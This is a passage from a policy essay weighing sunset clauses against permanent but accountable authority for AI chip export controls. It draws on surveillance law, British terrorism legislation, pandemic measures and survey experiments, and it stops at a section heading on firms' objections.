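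The existing orders run until 17 March 2027, so the law's expiry will have little practical effect for the first nine months. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not caused a substantial decline in the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone, citing The Intercept. Clayton wanted the law renewed soon and had reason to stress any damage, which makes his testimony more believable. But he warned that companies might start refusing to comply.

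After March, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be a drastic change for a programme with hundreds of thousands of targets. Six days before the lapse, Tom Cotton and Charles Grassley, who chair the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, prepared for that change much as Ford did in 1976. They asked the Secretary of State to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the same information and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to fill the gap.

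Congress may well restore section 702 before then. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, says renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. One candidate is the annual defence bill, which also carries the Chip Security Act. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether to include the renewal. Opponents object that members would then have to choose between funding the armed forces and demanding a warrant, with no separate vote on the warrant. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) quotes one opponent, Senator Ron Wyden, as saying he has never felt so close to real reform.

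An end date for a chip control would raise the same transition problem. If officials could issue multi-year orders under the control, how long it lasted would depend more on the length of the last order than on the end date. To make the date binding, the statute could require every order to end when the statute expires.

### Laws that ended

The pandemic produced many temporary laws, and a good number of them ended. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 put a two-year limit on most of its emergency powers. Ministers ended some early, and most of the rest expired in March 2022. Ministers extended a few by up to six months, including rules on remote court hearings, and Parliament then made much of the remote-hearing regime permanent. In the United States, the requirement that employers with fewer than 500 staff give paid leave for Covid ended on schedule at the end of 2020, nine months after it took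 effect.

Other pandemic measures ended late. Congress and federal health officials extended a national ban on many evictions several times, until the Supreme Court blocked it in August 2021. Successive health secretaries renewed the federal public health emergency about every 90 days from early 2020. For three years it looked like a nominal sunset, a date that officials extend so routinely that it rarely ends anything, but the government let it expire in May 2023 after the reason for it had faded.

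These cases show that end dates can work, but pandemic laws had advantages that a chip control might lack. Most people could see from weekly hospital figures that the danger was falling, while AI risk has no comparable public measure. The laws also placed heavy burdens on ordinary voters and businesses, who wanted them gone, whereas a location check on a data centre in Malaysia would barely affect American voters.

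### What the studies found

Very few people have counted how temporary laws end. Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, did so for Israel's parliament, the Knesset. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, he reports that temporary laws grew from 3.49% of all legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws in his study had expired, contrary to the common assumption that "the sun rarely sets on sunset legislation".

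This is the best evidence against the view that end dates are a sham. But in his summary he writes only "most", which could mean 55% or 95%, and he doesn't report how many of the expired laws came back as new temporary laws or as permanent ones. The study counts laws, and a legislature can let a law expire while keeping the policy. The US Congress did this when it passed section 702 to replace the Protect America Act of 2007, a temporary law that had already expired.

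Scholars often recommend end dates so that legislators can try a policy, measure the results and then decide whether to keep it. Bar-Siman-Tov's findings challenge the idea that the Knesset used temporary laws this way. A law can therefore expire without anyone having evaluated whether it worked.

Another kind of evidence comes from American states, many of which put end dates on their own agencies. Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976. Under such a law, an agency closes on a set date unless legislators review it and vote to keep it. Ryan Quandt of the Cicero Institute, a think tank, summarizes the research on these laws for another think tank, the Archbridge Institute, and calls it mixed. The first round of reviews probably closed a backlog of agencies of little value, but agencies then learned how to survive review and the process became routine. By the 1990s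 enthusiasm had faded, and several states had repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with audits.

Quandt and Tanner Jones, of the company Vulcan Technologies, then tried to measure whether these laws made states richer. Their 2025 paper in the Journal of Regulatory Economics, *An iridescent sunset*, uses about 60 years of data to compare states that adopted sunset provisions with states that didn't. On average, adoption was associated with a rise of about 27%, or roughly $9,000, in real economic output per person within ten years.

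That figure is implausibly large. A 27% gain over ten years is about 2.4% a year on top of normal growth, and output per person in the United States has usually grown by about 2% a year, so periodic reviews of state agencies would have had to more than double a state's growth rate. More likely, the adopting states differed from the others in ways the comparison missed. Consistent with this, the effect became "meaningfully smaller" once Jones and Quandt left out states without a good match, and some groups of adopting states showed small or negative effects. Only four states had adopted end dates for regulations as well as agencies, and the estimate for one of them, Tennessee, was about $3,000 per person.

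The paper appeared in an academic journal, which counts in its favour, but Quandt's employer works on state policy and his summary recommends stronger sunset laws. The study measures income, not the share of agencies that closed, so it doesn't show how often end dates take effect. It is more useful on design. Quandt argues that sunset laws bring gains only if the threat of expiry is credible, so he would require a fresh vote for each renewal and avoid automatic extensions.

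### Why the famous cases overstate persistence

People discussing sunset clauses often cite export controls, section 702 and British terrorism law, parts of which Parliament renewed as "temporary" for decades. These examples are well known partly because they kept being renewed, and each deadline brought another debate and more press coverage. A temporary tax rule that ends on time in its third year gets little coverage.

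There is also a purely statistical reason why people who judge by the laws in force can badly overestimate how often temporary laws persist. Suppose a legislature passes ten five-year laws every five years. Eight of them end on schedule, and legislators keep renewing the other two until they are 40 years old. After a few decades, the laws in force will include eight short-lived ones from the latest batch and sixteen long-lived ones, two from each of the last eight batches. Two-thirds of the temporary laws in force will be long-lived, even though 80% of those the legislature passes end on schedule.

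Even so, the Knesset's overall record isn't a good guide to chip controls, because its temporary laws deal with everything from budgets to court procedure. Security powers are the closest comparison, and they may be harder to end, since a legislator who lets one lapse risks blame for the next attack. The three American examples here were all renewed repeatedly. But three cases chosen for their fame aren't enough to estimate a rate, and two of them eventually lapsed, with no emergency order replacing them so far.

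### The arithmetic of renewal

Without a measured rate, it is still possible to work out what different rates would mean. Suppose a control lasts five years, and at each deadline there is a fixed chance *p* that legislators renew it for another five. The chance that it survives four renewals, and so is still in force after year 20, is *p* multiplied by itself four times. The control is certain to last its first five years, has a chance *p* of lasting another five, a chance *p*² of five more, and so on. Its average life is therefore

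5 × (1 + *p* + *p*² + …) = 5 / (1 − *p*) years.

If a control expires every five years unless legislators renew it, and they do so 90% of the time, it has a 66% chance of being renewed four times in a row and lasts 50 years on average. At a 50% renewal rate, the chance falls to 6% and the average life to 10 years.

| Chance of renewal at each deadline | Chance of surviving four renewals | Average life, five-year clause | Average life, one-year clause |
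|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 10 years | 2 years |
| 75% | 32% | 20 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 66% | 50 years | 10 years |
| 95% | 81% | 100 years | 20 years |

A few very long-lived controls raise the average lifespan. With a five-year clause and a 90% renewal rate, about half of all controls would have ended by year 35. The length of the clause matters as much as the renewal rate. Controls with a one-year clause and a 90% renewal rate last as long on average as controls with a five-year clause and a 50% renewal rate. But short clauses only help if legislators treat each deadline as a real decision. If annual renewal becomes a formality, as it did with the emergency notices for export control, the renewal rate rises and cancels the gain.

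The chance of renewal also varies from one control to another. Old controls can therefore look harder to end than new ones, even if no single control has changed, because the ones that were easy to end have mostly gone. Suppose half of all five-year controls have a 90% chance of renewal each time and the other half have a 50% chance. At the first deadline, legislators renew 70% of them. Of those that survive four renewals, 91% are the 90% kind, so the chance of renewal at the next deadline is about 87%.

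Section 215 was extended eight times before it finally lapsed, a renewal rate of 89%, and lasted more than 18 years. A five-year chip control that legislators expect to renew that often will probably outlive the conditions they designed it for. At a 90% renewal rate, the control has an 81% chance of still being in force after ten years. By then, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability would probably have fallen enough to make any fixed threshold on training runs far too loose.

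## What is the case for permanent authority that must answer for itself?

If legislators nearly always renew a control, its end date is a poor guide to how long it will last. Some lawyers and officials conclude that a government expecting to need a power indefinitely should ask for a permanent one, and should have to accept court review, reporting requirements and rights of appeal in return.

On this argument, an end date weakens scrutiny when a law is first passed. A legislator who doubts a security bill can support it more easily if it will expire in two years, and she presses less hard over the details because she expects to look at it again. There is also little reason to spend a year setting up an appeals body for a power that is about to end. By the deadline, officials rely on the power and warn against losing it, and legislators usually get a yes-or-no vote on the existing text. The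 power then continues with its original gaps. The sponsor of a permanent law has to explain why the country will still need it in twenty years, and critics who can't count on an end date have a reason to hold out for safeguards.

In a foreword to *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022), the constitutional scholar Lord Norton warns of the same "false sense of security". If the argument is right, we would expect permanent laws to have safeguards from the start and temporary laws to gain them slowly. Britain's terrorism laws offer a way to test this, because some have been temporary and others permanent.

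### Britain's temporary terrorism Acts

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It banned the Irish Republican Army and widened police powers of arrest. Ministers could issue exclusion orders barring a person from Great Britain or from Northern Ireland. Police could hold a suspect for two days, and the Home Secretary could add five more without a judge's approval. Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary, called the powers "unprecedented in peacetime", according to the Home Office's *Legislation Against Terrorism* (1998).

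Both Houses of Parliament had to renew the powers every six months, and from March 1976 every year. The renewal debates never led to repeal, according to *Independent Review of Terrorism Laws* (Anderson, 2014). David Anderson was then the independent reviewer, an outsider the government appoints to examine how it uses these laws. Parliament did replace the Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989, each time keeping "Temporary Provisions" in the title.

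The reasons for keeping the powers changed over time. Roy Hattersley, the Labour opposition's home affairs spokesman, traced the changes in a Commons debate (Hansard, 1983). In 1975 ministers said that visible action against terrorists would protect law-abiding Irish people in Britain from a backlash. Later they cited catching and deterring terrorists, and detaining people to gather information. By 1983 the newest reason was international terrorism. Hattersley also quoted a government-commissioned review by Earl Jellicoe, which found "no clear proof" that the arrest powers were, or were not, essential.

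Safeguards came slowly, as the argument predicts. The first outside review began three years after the Act, and ministers told the reviewer, Lord Shackleton, to start by "accepting the continuing need" for the law. So he could recommend improvements, such as quarterly statistics, but could not ask whether Britain needed the Act. Jellicoe complained in 1983 that the word "temporary" rang "increasingly hollow". He proposed that each Act end after five years with no extension, so that Parliament would have to pass a new bill and could amend it line by line. The 1984 Act adopted his limit and several of his safeguards. It also extended the arrest powers to international terrorism.

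Yearly independent reviews began at the same time but had no basis in statute, according to the University of Birmingham's *The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2018). In 1987 one reviewer, Viscount Colville, recommended that the exclusion power lapse, and ministers let it lapse about ten years later. In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had broken the European Convention by holding suspects for more than four days without taking them before a judge. The government formally opted out of that obligation, and the Home Secretary kept the power to extend detention.

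Expiry dates did, however, help. Anderson writes that the need for annual renewal prompted independent review, since ministers wanted something to reassure doubters in the renewal debates. Independent review, which later made permanent terrorism law more accountable, therefore came out of temporary law.

### Lord Lloyd's case for a permanent law

In December 1995, during an IRA ceasefire, ministers asked Lord Lloyd of Berwick, a senior judge, whether the United Kingdom would still need special terrorism laws if Northern Ireland reached a lasting peace. In his report the next year, he concluded that it would, because the threat also came from other sources. In an appendix, the terrorism scholar Paul Wilkinson pointed to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground and estimated that religious fanaticism was the main motive of more than a third of active international terrorist groups.

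Lloyd also set tests for such a law. It should stay as close as possible to ordinary criminal law, strike a fair balance between security and liberty, add safeguards alongside new powers, and comply with human rights treaties. The Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission's *Counter-Terrorism and Protecting Human Rights* (2004) later called these tests not demanding enough and recommended adding more effective democratic control.

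*Permanent anti-terrorist law proposed*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, reports that Lloyd wanted to cut the maximum detention before charge from seven days to four, and detention at ports from 24 hours to six. He also wanted to end exclusion orders and, once peace came, Northern Ireland's special courts without juries. But he wanted to broaden the definition of terrorism and make convicted terrorists forfeit their property unless they could prove it had not come from crime.

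Michael Howard, the Conservative Home Secretary, replied that it was too early to decide while there was no lasting peace, according to Hansard's *Anti-terrorist Legislation*. The Labour government elected in 1997 took up the idea. Its consultation paper noted that the "temporary" powers were still in force after 24 years, and that every reviewer had agreed the threat justified renewing them. It proposed a permanent law that would abolish exclusion orders and have judges approve longer detention. Extra powers specific to Northern Ireland would stay temporary, if they were needed at all, because the government expected that threat to fade.

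Parliament passed the Terrorism Act 2000 on broadly these lines, and Britain dropped its opt-out from the Convention in 2001, once judges had taken over decisions on detention. The permanent law thus brought in a safeguard that 26 years of temporary Acts had not. But the new Act was also wider. It extended to domestic groups with no link to Ireland, and Statewatch described it as broader in scope and application than the emergency laws it replaced. Some critics wanted neither permanent nor temporary powers. In its *Response to Government Consultation Paper on Legislation Against Terrorism*, Rights and Security International argued that the emergency laws were unnecessary and ineffective, and so opposed making them permanent.

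### How well the permanent Act answered for itself

Parliament soon expanded the permanent law. It raised the limit on detention before charge from seven days to 14 in 2003 and to 28 in 2006. Section 44 of the 2000 Act let police search people without suspicion in areas that a senior officer had designated. Each designation could last up to 28 days, but London's police renewed theirs continuously from 2001. Anderson reports that police used the power more than 250,000 times in the year to March 2009, and that about 40% of the people they stopped were not white.

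Lord Carlile, then the independent reviewer, repeatedly told the police that they were overusing section 44, and they eventually responded. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the power in 2010, in a case that began with two searches in 2003, and Parliament then repealed it. As of 2014, police had not searched anyone on the streets of Great Britain under a terrorism power that required no suspicion since March 2011. The safeguards worked, but they took most of a decade, and the ruling came from an international court that Parliament had not created for the purpose.

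The reviewer cannot overrule anyone, but access makes the post useful. Anderson read secret files, interviewed intelligence officers and published his conclusions, so ministers couldn't dismiss him as uninformed. Over three years he wrote nine reports with 63 recommendations. The Treasury accepted all 12 that concerned its procedures for freezing terrorist assets. The Home Office took about nine months to produce a nine-page reply to one 140-page report. Australia's equivalent reviewer can have people jailed for refusing to produce documents, yet he reported "no apparent response" from the government to any of his 21 recommendations in one year.

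Anderson credits the loosening of terrorism law after 2010 mostly to the election manifestos of the two parties that formed the new government, and to the voters who supported them. An expiry date also helped, because the 28-day detention limit needed fresh approval every year. In January 2011 the government let it lapse, and the limit fell back to 14 days. The government wanted to give up some powers, and found this easiest where the law would otherwise expire.

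### Do end dates entrench powers?

In *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013), the American law professor Emily Berman goes further than Lloyd and argues that end dates cause the harm they are supposed to prevent. Supporters of end dates expect that by the deadline the crisis atmosphere will have passed and Congress will know more. She argues that these expectations rest on inaccurate assumptions about how the world will change, and neglect the president's outsized role in counterterrorism policy. At renewal, Congress often still relied on "incomplete – and sometimes misleading – information", according to a passage that Molloy and colleagues quote. Legislators who worry about civil liberties also help an excessive bill to pass by insisting on an end date, and if the deadline then corrects nothing, the excess becomes entrenched.

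British debates give her some support. In 2003 the House of Lords renewed a power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely after only four members, including the minister, had spoken, according to Molloy and colleagues. The following year, Britain's highest court declared that power incompatible with human rights law. A House of Commons committee spent 32 minutes on a five-year extension of a later set of restrictions on suspects.

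Section 215, the power the American government used to collect phone records in bulk, is a harder test for Berman. Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* argues that the 2015 reform needed both the expiry date and the leaks by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. Congress had kept renewing the section before the leaks, but once the public knew about the programme, the deadline forced members to vote on it. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* suggests that without a deadline, the programme might have continued unchanged while members kept arguing.

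Berman has good reason to say that expiry alone rarely corrects a bad law. Her larger claim is much harder to establish because it depends on what Congress would have passed otherwise. Permanent laws become entrenched too. In *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, Lauenroth (2025) cites the 2001 authorisation for military force, which Congress passed without an end date after the September 11 attacks. Presidents later relied on it to use force against groups that did not exist in 2001. Lauenroth argues that a sunset would almost certainly have led to a narrower law over time.

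The law professor Jacob Gersen, in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), defends end dates for a different reason. When a risk is newly recognised, legislators know little about it and may overreact. A temporary law limits the harm from their mistakes and lets them adjust once they have learned more. This argument fits chip controls well in one respect, because nobody has yet run location checks on millions of exported chips. But it holds only if somebody collects the evidence and legislators use it, and the study of Israel's temporary laws gave reason to doubt that this happens.

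Antonios Kouroutakis, a constitutional lawyer who wrote a 2016 book on the value of sunset clauses, sees them as a way for legislatures to keep control of exceptional powers. Emergency laws depart from ordinary legal standards, and a time limit marks that departure as an exception. But in an article that Molloy and colleagues quote, he and Sofia Ranchordás warn that an end date's power to win consensus "frequently evolves into a vice". Kouroutakis, one of the leading defenders of sunset clauses, therefore accepts much of Berman's diagnosis.

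Supporters of end dates and supporters of permanent authority both want real review. Molloy and colleagues conclude that an end date protects democracy only if somebody examines the law properly before renewing it. The date sets a deadline for somebody to act, and the power ends if nobody does. A permanent authority needs another source of that pressure.

### Who could overrule a chip rule?

In most areas of American regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 makes agencies answer for their rules. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and explain its final decision. People the rule harms can then sue, and a court can strike the rule down if it is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's legal powers or ignores required procedure.

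Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act removes most of this for export control. It exempts everything officials do under the Act from the 1946 law's rules on notice and comment, its rules on formal agency hearings, and its chapter on judicial review. The Commerce Department must still hold a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, and an exporter can appeal against a licence refusal to a senior official in the same department. Courts can still hear constitutional claims. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court held that similar language in the older export law did not protect an official who plainly broke the statute. But a judge ordinarily could not strike down a chip rule for being badly reasoned or unsupported by evidence.

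The House's Chip Security Act amendment of June 2026 adopts the same provision, applying section 1762 to the chip requirements "in the same manner and to the same extent". It also applies section 1761(h), which keeps much of the information that companies give the Commerce Department from the public but not from Congress.

The drafters added some procedural requirements. Commerce would have to publish proposed regulations within 270 days, ask for feedback on certain points, and consult the public before issuing its final rule. But the Secretary would decide the form of that consultation and would have no duty to respond to comments. Later enhancements to the mechanisms would need a public assessment but no proposed rule. Section 1762 would remove the usual way to challenge the Secretary in court for skipping any of these steps.

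Suppose Commerce required quarterly inspections at a Malaysian data centre but accepted signed statements from a competitor in Singapore. The amendment allows requirements to differ "by geographical region and by party", for reasons that include foreign policy. The Malaysian firm could write to Commerce, ask the chip's manufacturer to lobby for it, or complain to its own government. It could hardly sue, because the Supreme Court has held that foreigners outside US territory generally have no rights under the US Constitution, and section 1762 removes the ordinary statutory claim.

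If Congress passes this text, it will create a permanent authority that reports to Congress but that no court can review in the ordinary way. Adding an end date would not fix that, because a five-year version with the same clause would be just as hard to challenge during those five years and after each renewal.

American law already has a better model in its rules for designating foreign terrorist organisations. Under a 1996 statute, each State Department designation originally expired after two years unless the department renewed it. In 2004 Congress replaced the expiry with a right to petition for removal every two years and a compulsory review at least every five. It kept the existing right to challenge a designation in a federal appeals court, which may examine classified evidence in private. The Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group, used these procedures for years. In 2012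 the court ordered the department to decide on its petition within four months, and the department removed the group from the list. The process was slow and helped only a group that could pay for lawyers, but it shows that courts can review decisions that depend on secret evidence about foreigners.

### Objections to a permanent power

A permanent power passes to every later government, including ones its creators would not have trusted. A future administration could use its record of where chips are to favour friendly buyers or to put pressure on a country during a trade dispute. Temporary powers protect against this less than they seem to, since five successive British prime ministers inherited or renewed the "temporary" terrorism Acts. But judicial review wouldn't necessarily prevent such misuse either. A court can only enforce the limits in a statute, and "foreign policy objectives" would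 cover almost any reason for treating buyers differently. The law would have to state narrower purposes, such as detecting smuggling, before a judge could rule that an official had exceeded them.

Legislators may also stop paying attention once there is no deadline. Britain's record is mixed. Parliament kept debating terrorism law after 2000, but the House of Commons Library's *Reviewing counter-terrorism legislation* (2010) observes that new attacks seemed to prompt more legislation. A duty to debate the reviewer's report each year might help, though Lord Carlile called Britain's renewal debates "a bit of a fiction", and a debate with nothing at stake could well be worse.

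End dates have their clearest advantage in correcting mistakes. If a president wants to keep a permanent power, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to repeal it over a veto. An expiring power ends if either chamber fails to renew it, as section 702 of the surveillance law did in June 2026. Congress can't avoid this problem by reserving the right to cancel chip rules by its own vote, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such a vote has legal force only if the president has a chance to veto it. Courts can strike down an unlawful rule, but it isn't their role to replace a computing threshold that is lawful but obsolete, as chip thresholds are likely to become within a few years.

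Supporters of permanence can answer part of this by separating the authority from the rules made under it, as the British government did when it proposed permanent general powers and temporary powers for Northern Ireland. They still have to accept that the authority itself will be harder to repeal, so their case depends on whether the safeguards are real.

### What accountability would minimally require

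An authority is accountable if its holder must give reasons, report, and face review by a body that can overrule it. The June amendment partly meets the first two requirements.

| Requirement | What the June amendment provides | What would meet the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Proposed and final rules, with public consultation in a form the Secretary chooses | Published evidence for each rule, answers to the main objections, and an explanation to any owner who faces stricter checks |
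| Reports | Reports to congressional committees, with the assessments of the mechanisms ending after five years | Public yearly figures on chips checked, failed checks, false alarms and penalties, for as long as the rule lasts |
| Independent examination | None | A reviewer outside Commerce who can read secret files and ask whether the rule should continue, with a deadline for the government's reply |
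| Power to overrule | Commerce itself, or Congress by passing a new law; courts only in extreme cases | A court that can set aside a rule that lacks evidence or exceeds the statute, open to foreign owners of covered chips |

Congress could narrow the exemption from judicial review with a short amendment. It could keep section 1762 in place for individual licence decisions, which are numerous and often depend on intelligence, and restore ordinary review for general rules about what exported chips must contain. Commerce would probably object that lawsuits cause delay and that comment periods warn smugglers of new rules. The 1946 law already addresses part of this objection, because its notice-and-comment rules don't apply to foreign affairs functions and an agency may skip them for good cause. The blanket exemption in section 1762 goes well beyond those exceptions.

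Access for foreign owners would be harder to win, because members of Congress rarely want to give overseas companies new rights to sue the US government. Yet those companies would be the ones subject to the checks. Even if they could sue, a foreign government might not accept an American court as a neutral judge of American policy. It might want a say in the rules or a right to leave.

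## Do end dates make legislators, firms and the public more willing to accept controls?

Supporters of end dates also argue that people who would reject a permanent control will accept one that is due to end. If they are right, an end date could be worth having even if it does nothing to improve the rule and legislators later renew the rule, because without the end date there might be no rule. Supporters have to persuade groups with very different stakes. Legislators have to vote for a chip control, chipmakers and chip owners have to operate under it, and the wider public mostly has to tolerate it.

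### Why an end date might change people's minds

Opponents have two reasons to mind a law less if it will expire. They expect its harm to be shorter, and they get a second chance to defeat it, since it ends unless its supporters win another vote. Gersen, who defends temporary laws, adds that an end date spreads the burden of enacting a law over time, and people tend to give less weight to burdens that fall in the future.

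An end date may also change what people think of a law's sponsors. Sponsors willing to let their law lapse can seem sincere, but they can also seem unsure that it will work or worried about a fight. The law's supporters may like it less because they can no longer count on it lasting. An end date could therefore raise or lower total support, so its effect has to be measured.

### An experiment with 1,639 Americans

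In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) tested whether end dates increase public support for legislation. They ran a randomised experiment with 1,639 US adults, recruited in autumn 2019 through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read a short description of one bill, presented as being before Congress, and rated their support for it from 1 to 7.

The bills varied at random in their aim, ideology and end date. Each aimed either to reduce deaths from drug overdoses or to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes or disabilities. The policy was liberal, neutral or conservative. For example, the liberal drug bill legalised supervised places to use drugs, and the conservative one raised the penalties for possession. Some bills had no end date. Others had a standard clause, under which they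 would expire in five years unless Congress renewed them, or a conditional clause, under which they would expire in five years unless the federal health department certified that they had worked. The descriptions did not name a party, so participants had to infer from the policy which side had proposed the bill.

Over the whole sample, neither clause made a significant difference to support. The averages for liberals and conservatives show more movement.

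| Who read which bill | No end date | Standard clause | Conditional clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, conservative bill | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives, liberal bill | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals, liberal bill | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives, conservative bill | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

An end date raised liberals' support for conservative bills by a little over half a point. Their average stayed below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so they still opposed the bills, but less firmly. End dates did not raise conservatives' support for liberal bills. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because liberals compromise in return for an end date and conservatives don't.

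The evidence for a contrast between the two groups is weaker than the title suggests. Only about 60 conservatives read each version of the liberal bills. Based on the standard errors that Underhill and Ayres report, the standard clause could have had any effect on those conservatives' support from a fall of about 0.95 points to a rise of about 0.6, a range that includes the rise among liberals. Underhill and Ayres also ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they acknowledge that both policy goals were fairly liberal. A bill on border security might have produced a different pattern. The finding that end dates did not raise support overall is much firmer because it rests on the full sample.

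End dates also had no significant effect, across all participants, on whether the sponsors seemed to be acting in good faith. Liberals thought slightly better of a conservative bill's sponsors when it had the standard clause, and conservatives thought slightly better of a liberal bill's sponsors when it had the conditional clause, but both results were only marginally significant. The conservatives who thought better of the sponsors were no more supportive of the bill.

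The clauses had a clearer effect on expectations. Participants who read about either kind of end date thought Congress less likely to keep the law if it proved ineffective. Among people whose bill had an end date, conservatives rated the likelihood that Congress would keep a failed law at 3.60 out of 7, against 2.93 for liberals. Someone who expects Congress to renew a law regardless has little reason to value its end date. Underhill and Ayres suggest, as a hypothesis for later work, that conservatives' greater scepticism may help to explain why end dates didn't change their support.

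### Tracking apps in the pandemic

Pandemic tracking apps resemble location checks on chips more closely than Medicaid bills do, because the apps and the checks both send information about people or their property to someone they may not trust. Lewandowsky, Dennis and colleagues surveyed British adults in March and April 2020 for *Public acceptance of privacy-encroaching policies to address the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), which analysed 1,810 responses from the first round and 1,446 from the second. Each participant read about one hypothetical scheme. In the mild scheme, people could choose to download a government tracking app. In the severe scheme, the government tracked every mobile phone, nobody could opt out, and the authorities could use the data to fine or arrest people who broke lockdown. The second round added a voluntary Bluetooth scheme that did not reveal anyone's identity to the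 government.

At first, about 70% of participants accepted the mild and Bluetooth schemes, and more than 60% accepted the severe one. Acceptance of every scheme rose when Lewandowsky and colleagues asked participants to suppose that the government had to delete the data after six months.

But the researchers asked this only of people who had just called the scheme unacceptable, then added those who changed their minds to those who had already accepted. Acceptance could therefore rise but not fall. Suppose 65 people out of 100 accept a scheme, and 10 of the other 35 accept it once it has a time limit. The total becomes 75, even if some of the first 65 would have decided that an app due to wipe its data in six months wasn't worth the trouble. People who have just refused something may also feel they ought to accept an improved offer. So the survey is good evidence that a time limit persuades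 some people who had refused, but poor evidence that it raises acceptance overall.

Parallel surveys in Germany raise a similar doubt. *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies* (Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2021) found that between 55% and 64% of participants accepted the various schemes at first, with the severe scheme lowest. These differences almost disappeared once participants considered follow-up options, such as ending the tracking and deleting the data after six months. The time limit may have reassured people so much that compulsion no longer bothered them, or most people may accept almost any scheme when asked a second time with a concession attached.

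Zhang, Kreps and colleagues (2020), in *Americans’ perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided this problem by assigning the end condition at random. In June 2020, 1,883 American smartphone owners each read a short news article about a tracking app and rated how likely they were to download it. Some articles said the app would expire when federal health officials declared the pandemic over, some said it would expire once there was a successful vaccine, and the rest did not mention expiry. The average rating was 47 out of 100, and the expiry condition had no significant effect on it. Data storage was the only one of the six varied features that had a significant effect. Keeping the data on users' phones instead of a central server raised the rating by 5.4 points.

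This is the best-designed of the pandemic studies, but it tested a weak kind of end date. Both conditions were events that might have been years away, and people who read nothing about expiry may have assumed that the app would end with the pandemic anyway. On average, participants judged only 3.2 of five statements about their app correctly, so some probably missed the line about expiry. A firm date might have more effect.

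The other results suggest that people cared more about who would hold the data and what they might do with it. In Britain, trust in the government was by far the strongest predictor of whether somebody accepted a scheme. In the United States, the feature that mattered was keeping data away from a central authority.

Survey answers were also a poor guide to what people did. Garrett, White and colleagues (2021), in *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia*, found wide acceptance of tracking in principle but a large gap between those attitudes and use of the government's app. Australian law required the government to destroy the data once the app was no longer effective, and barred anyone from forcing people to install it. By July 2020 the app had 6.5 million downloads, about half the government's target. The legal protections were not enough to reach the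 target, though nobody can tell how many downloads the app would have had without them.

Acceptance also faded with time. According to *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App*, just over half of respondents in England and Wales supported the app when it launched in autumn 2020, but by July 2021 opponents outnumbered supporters. In Germany, Kozyreva and colleagues found that the share who would let the government see people's medical records fell from 68% in March 2020 to 35% in November, when infections were rising again. A government that wins consent for a measure in a crisis may therefore find the public much less willing to renew it.

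The public's view probably matters less for chip controls than it did for tracking apps, which millions of people had to install. A location check needs the cooperation of chipmakers and data-centre operators, and most voters will never notice it.

### Bills in Congress

Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel (2015) studied whether end dates affect a bill's chance of becoming law. According to Underhill and Ayres's summary, they took a random sample of 1,025 bills from the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009), about 31% of which had some time limit. Of the bills with end dates, 13% became law (roughly 40 bills), compared with 5% of the permanent ones (roughly 35).

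The raw gap can't show that end dates caused it, because sponsors don't attach them at random. If sponsors attach them mainly to contested bills, the comparison understates the effect, since those bills would have done badly anyway. The comparison could also overstate the effect, because sponsors may take more care over the details, including the duration, of a bill they expect to pass. Many bills that renew routine spending programmes also run for a fixed term, and Congress tends to pass those whatever it thinks of sunset clauses.

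Fagan and Bilgel's statistical model gives a smaller figure. An end date raised a bill's chance of passing by about 60% on average, or by about 20% if the bill already had another time limit. If these are proportional increases, a 60% rise would lift a 5% chance to 8%, so more than half of the raw gap would come from other differences between the bills. The model also assumes that temporary laws are easier to enact, which is close to the point in dispute. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, the summary of a longer work that also uses 1,025 bills from the 110th Congress, claims only "qualified support" for the theory that temporary laws meet less opposition.

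A higher passage rate would not show who changed their minds, either. Underhill and Ayres point to the 2017 tax cuts, many of which had end dates. Without those dates, the projected ten-year cost would have been $2.2 trillion instead of about $1.5 trillion. The lower figure let Republicans use a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the end dates helped the law pass without winning a single Democratic senator's vote. End dates could hardly help a chip control pass this way, because it costs the Treasury very little.

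The chip bills offer a small test of whether legislators need end dates. The Chip Security Act cleared a House committee with no votes against it, and the text that followed in June 2026 put no end date on its main requirement. Legislators from both parties were evidently willing to proceed without one. An end date is most useful as a concession to legislators who might otherwise block a bill, and few members of Congress seem to oppose location checks strongly enough to need it. The time limits in the AI OVERWATCH and SAFE Chips bills mostly restrain the Commerce Department from loosening the rules, so they are not concessions of this kind.

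### What firms have objected to

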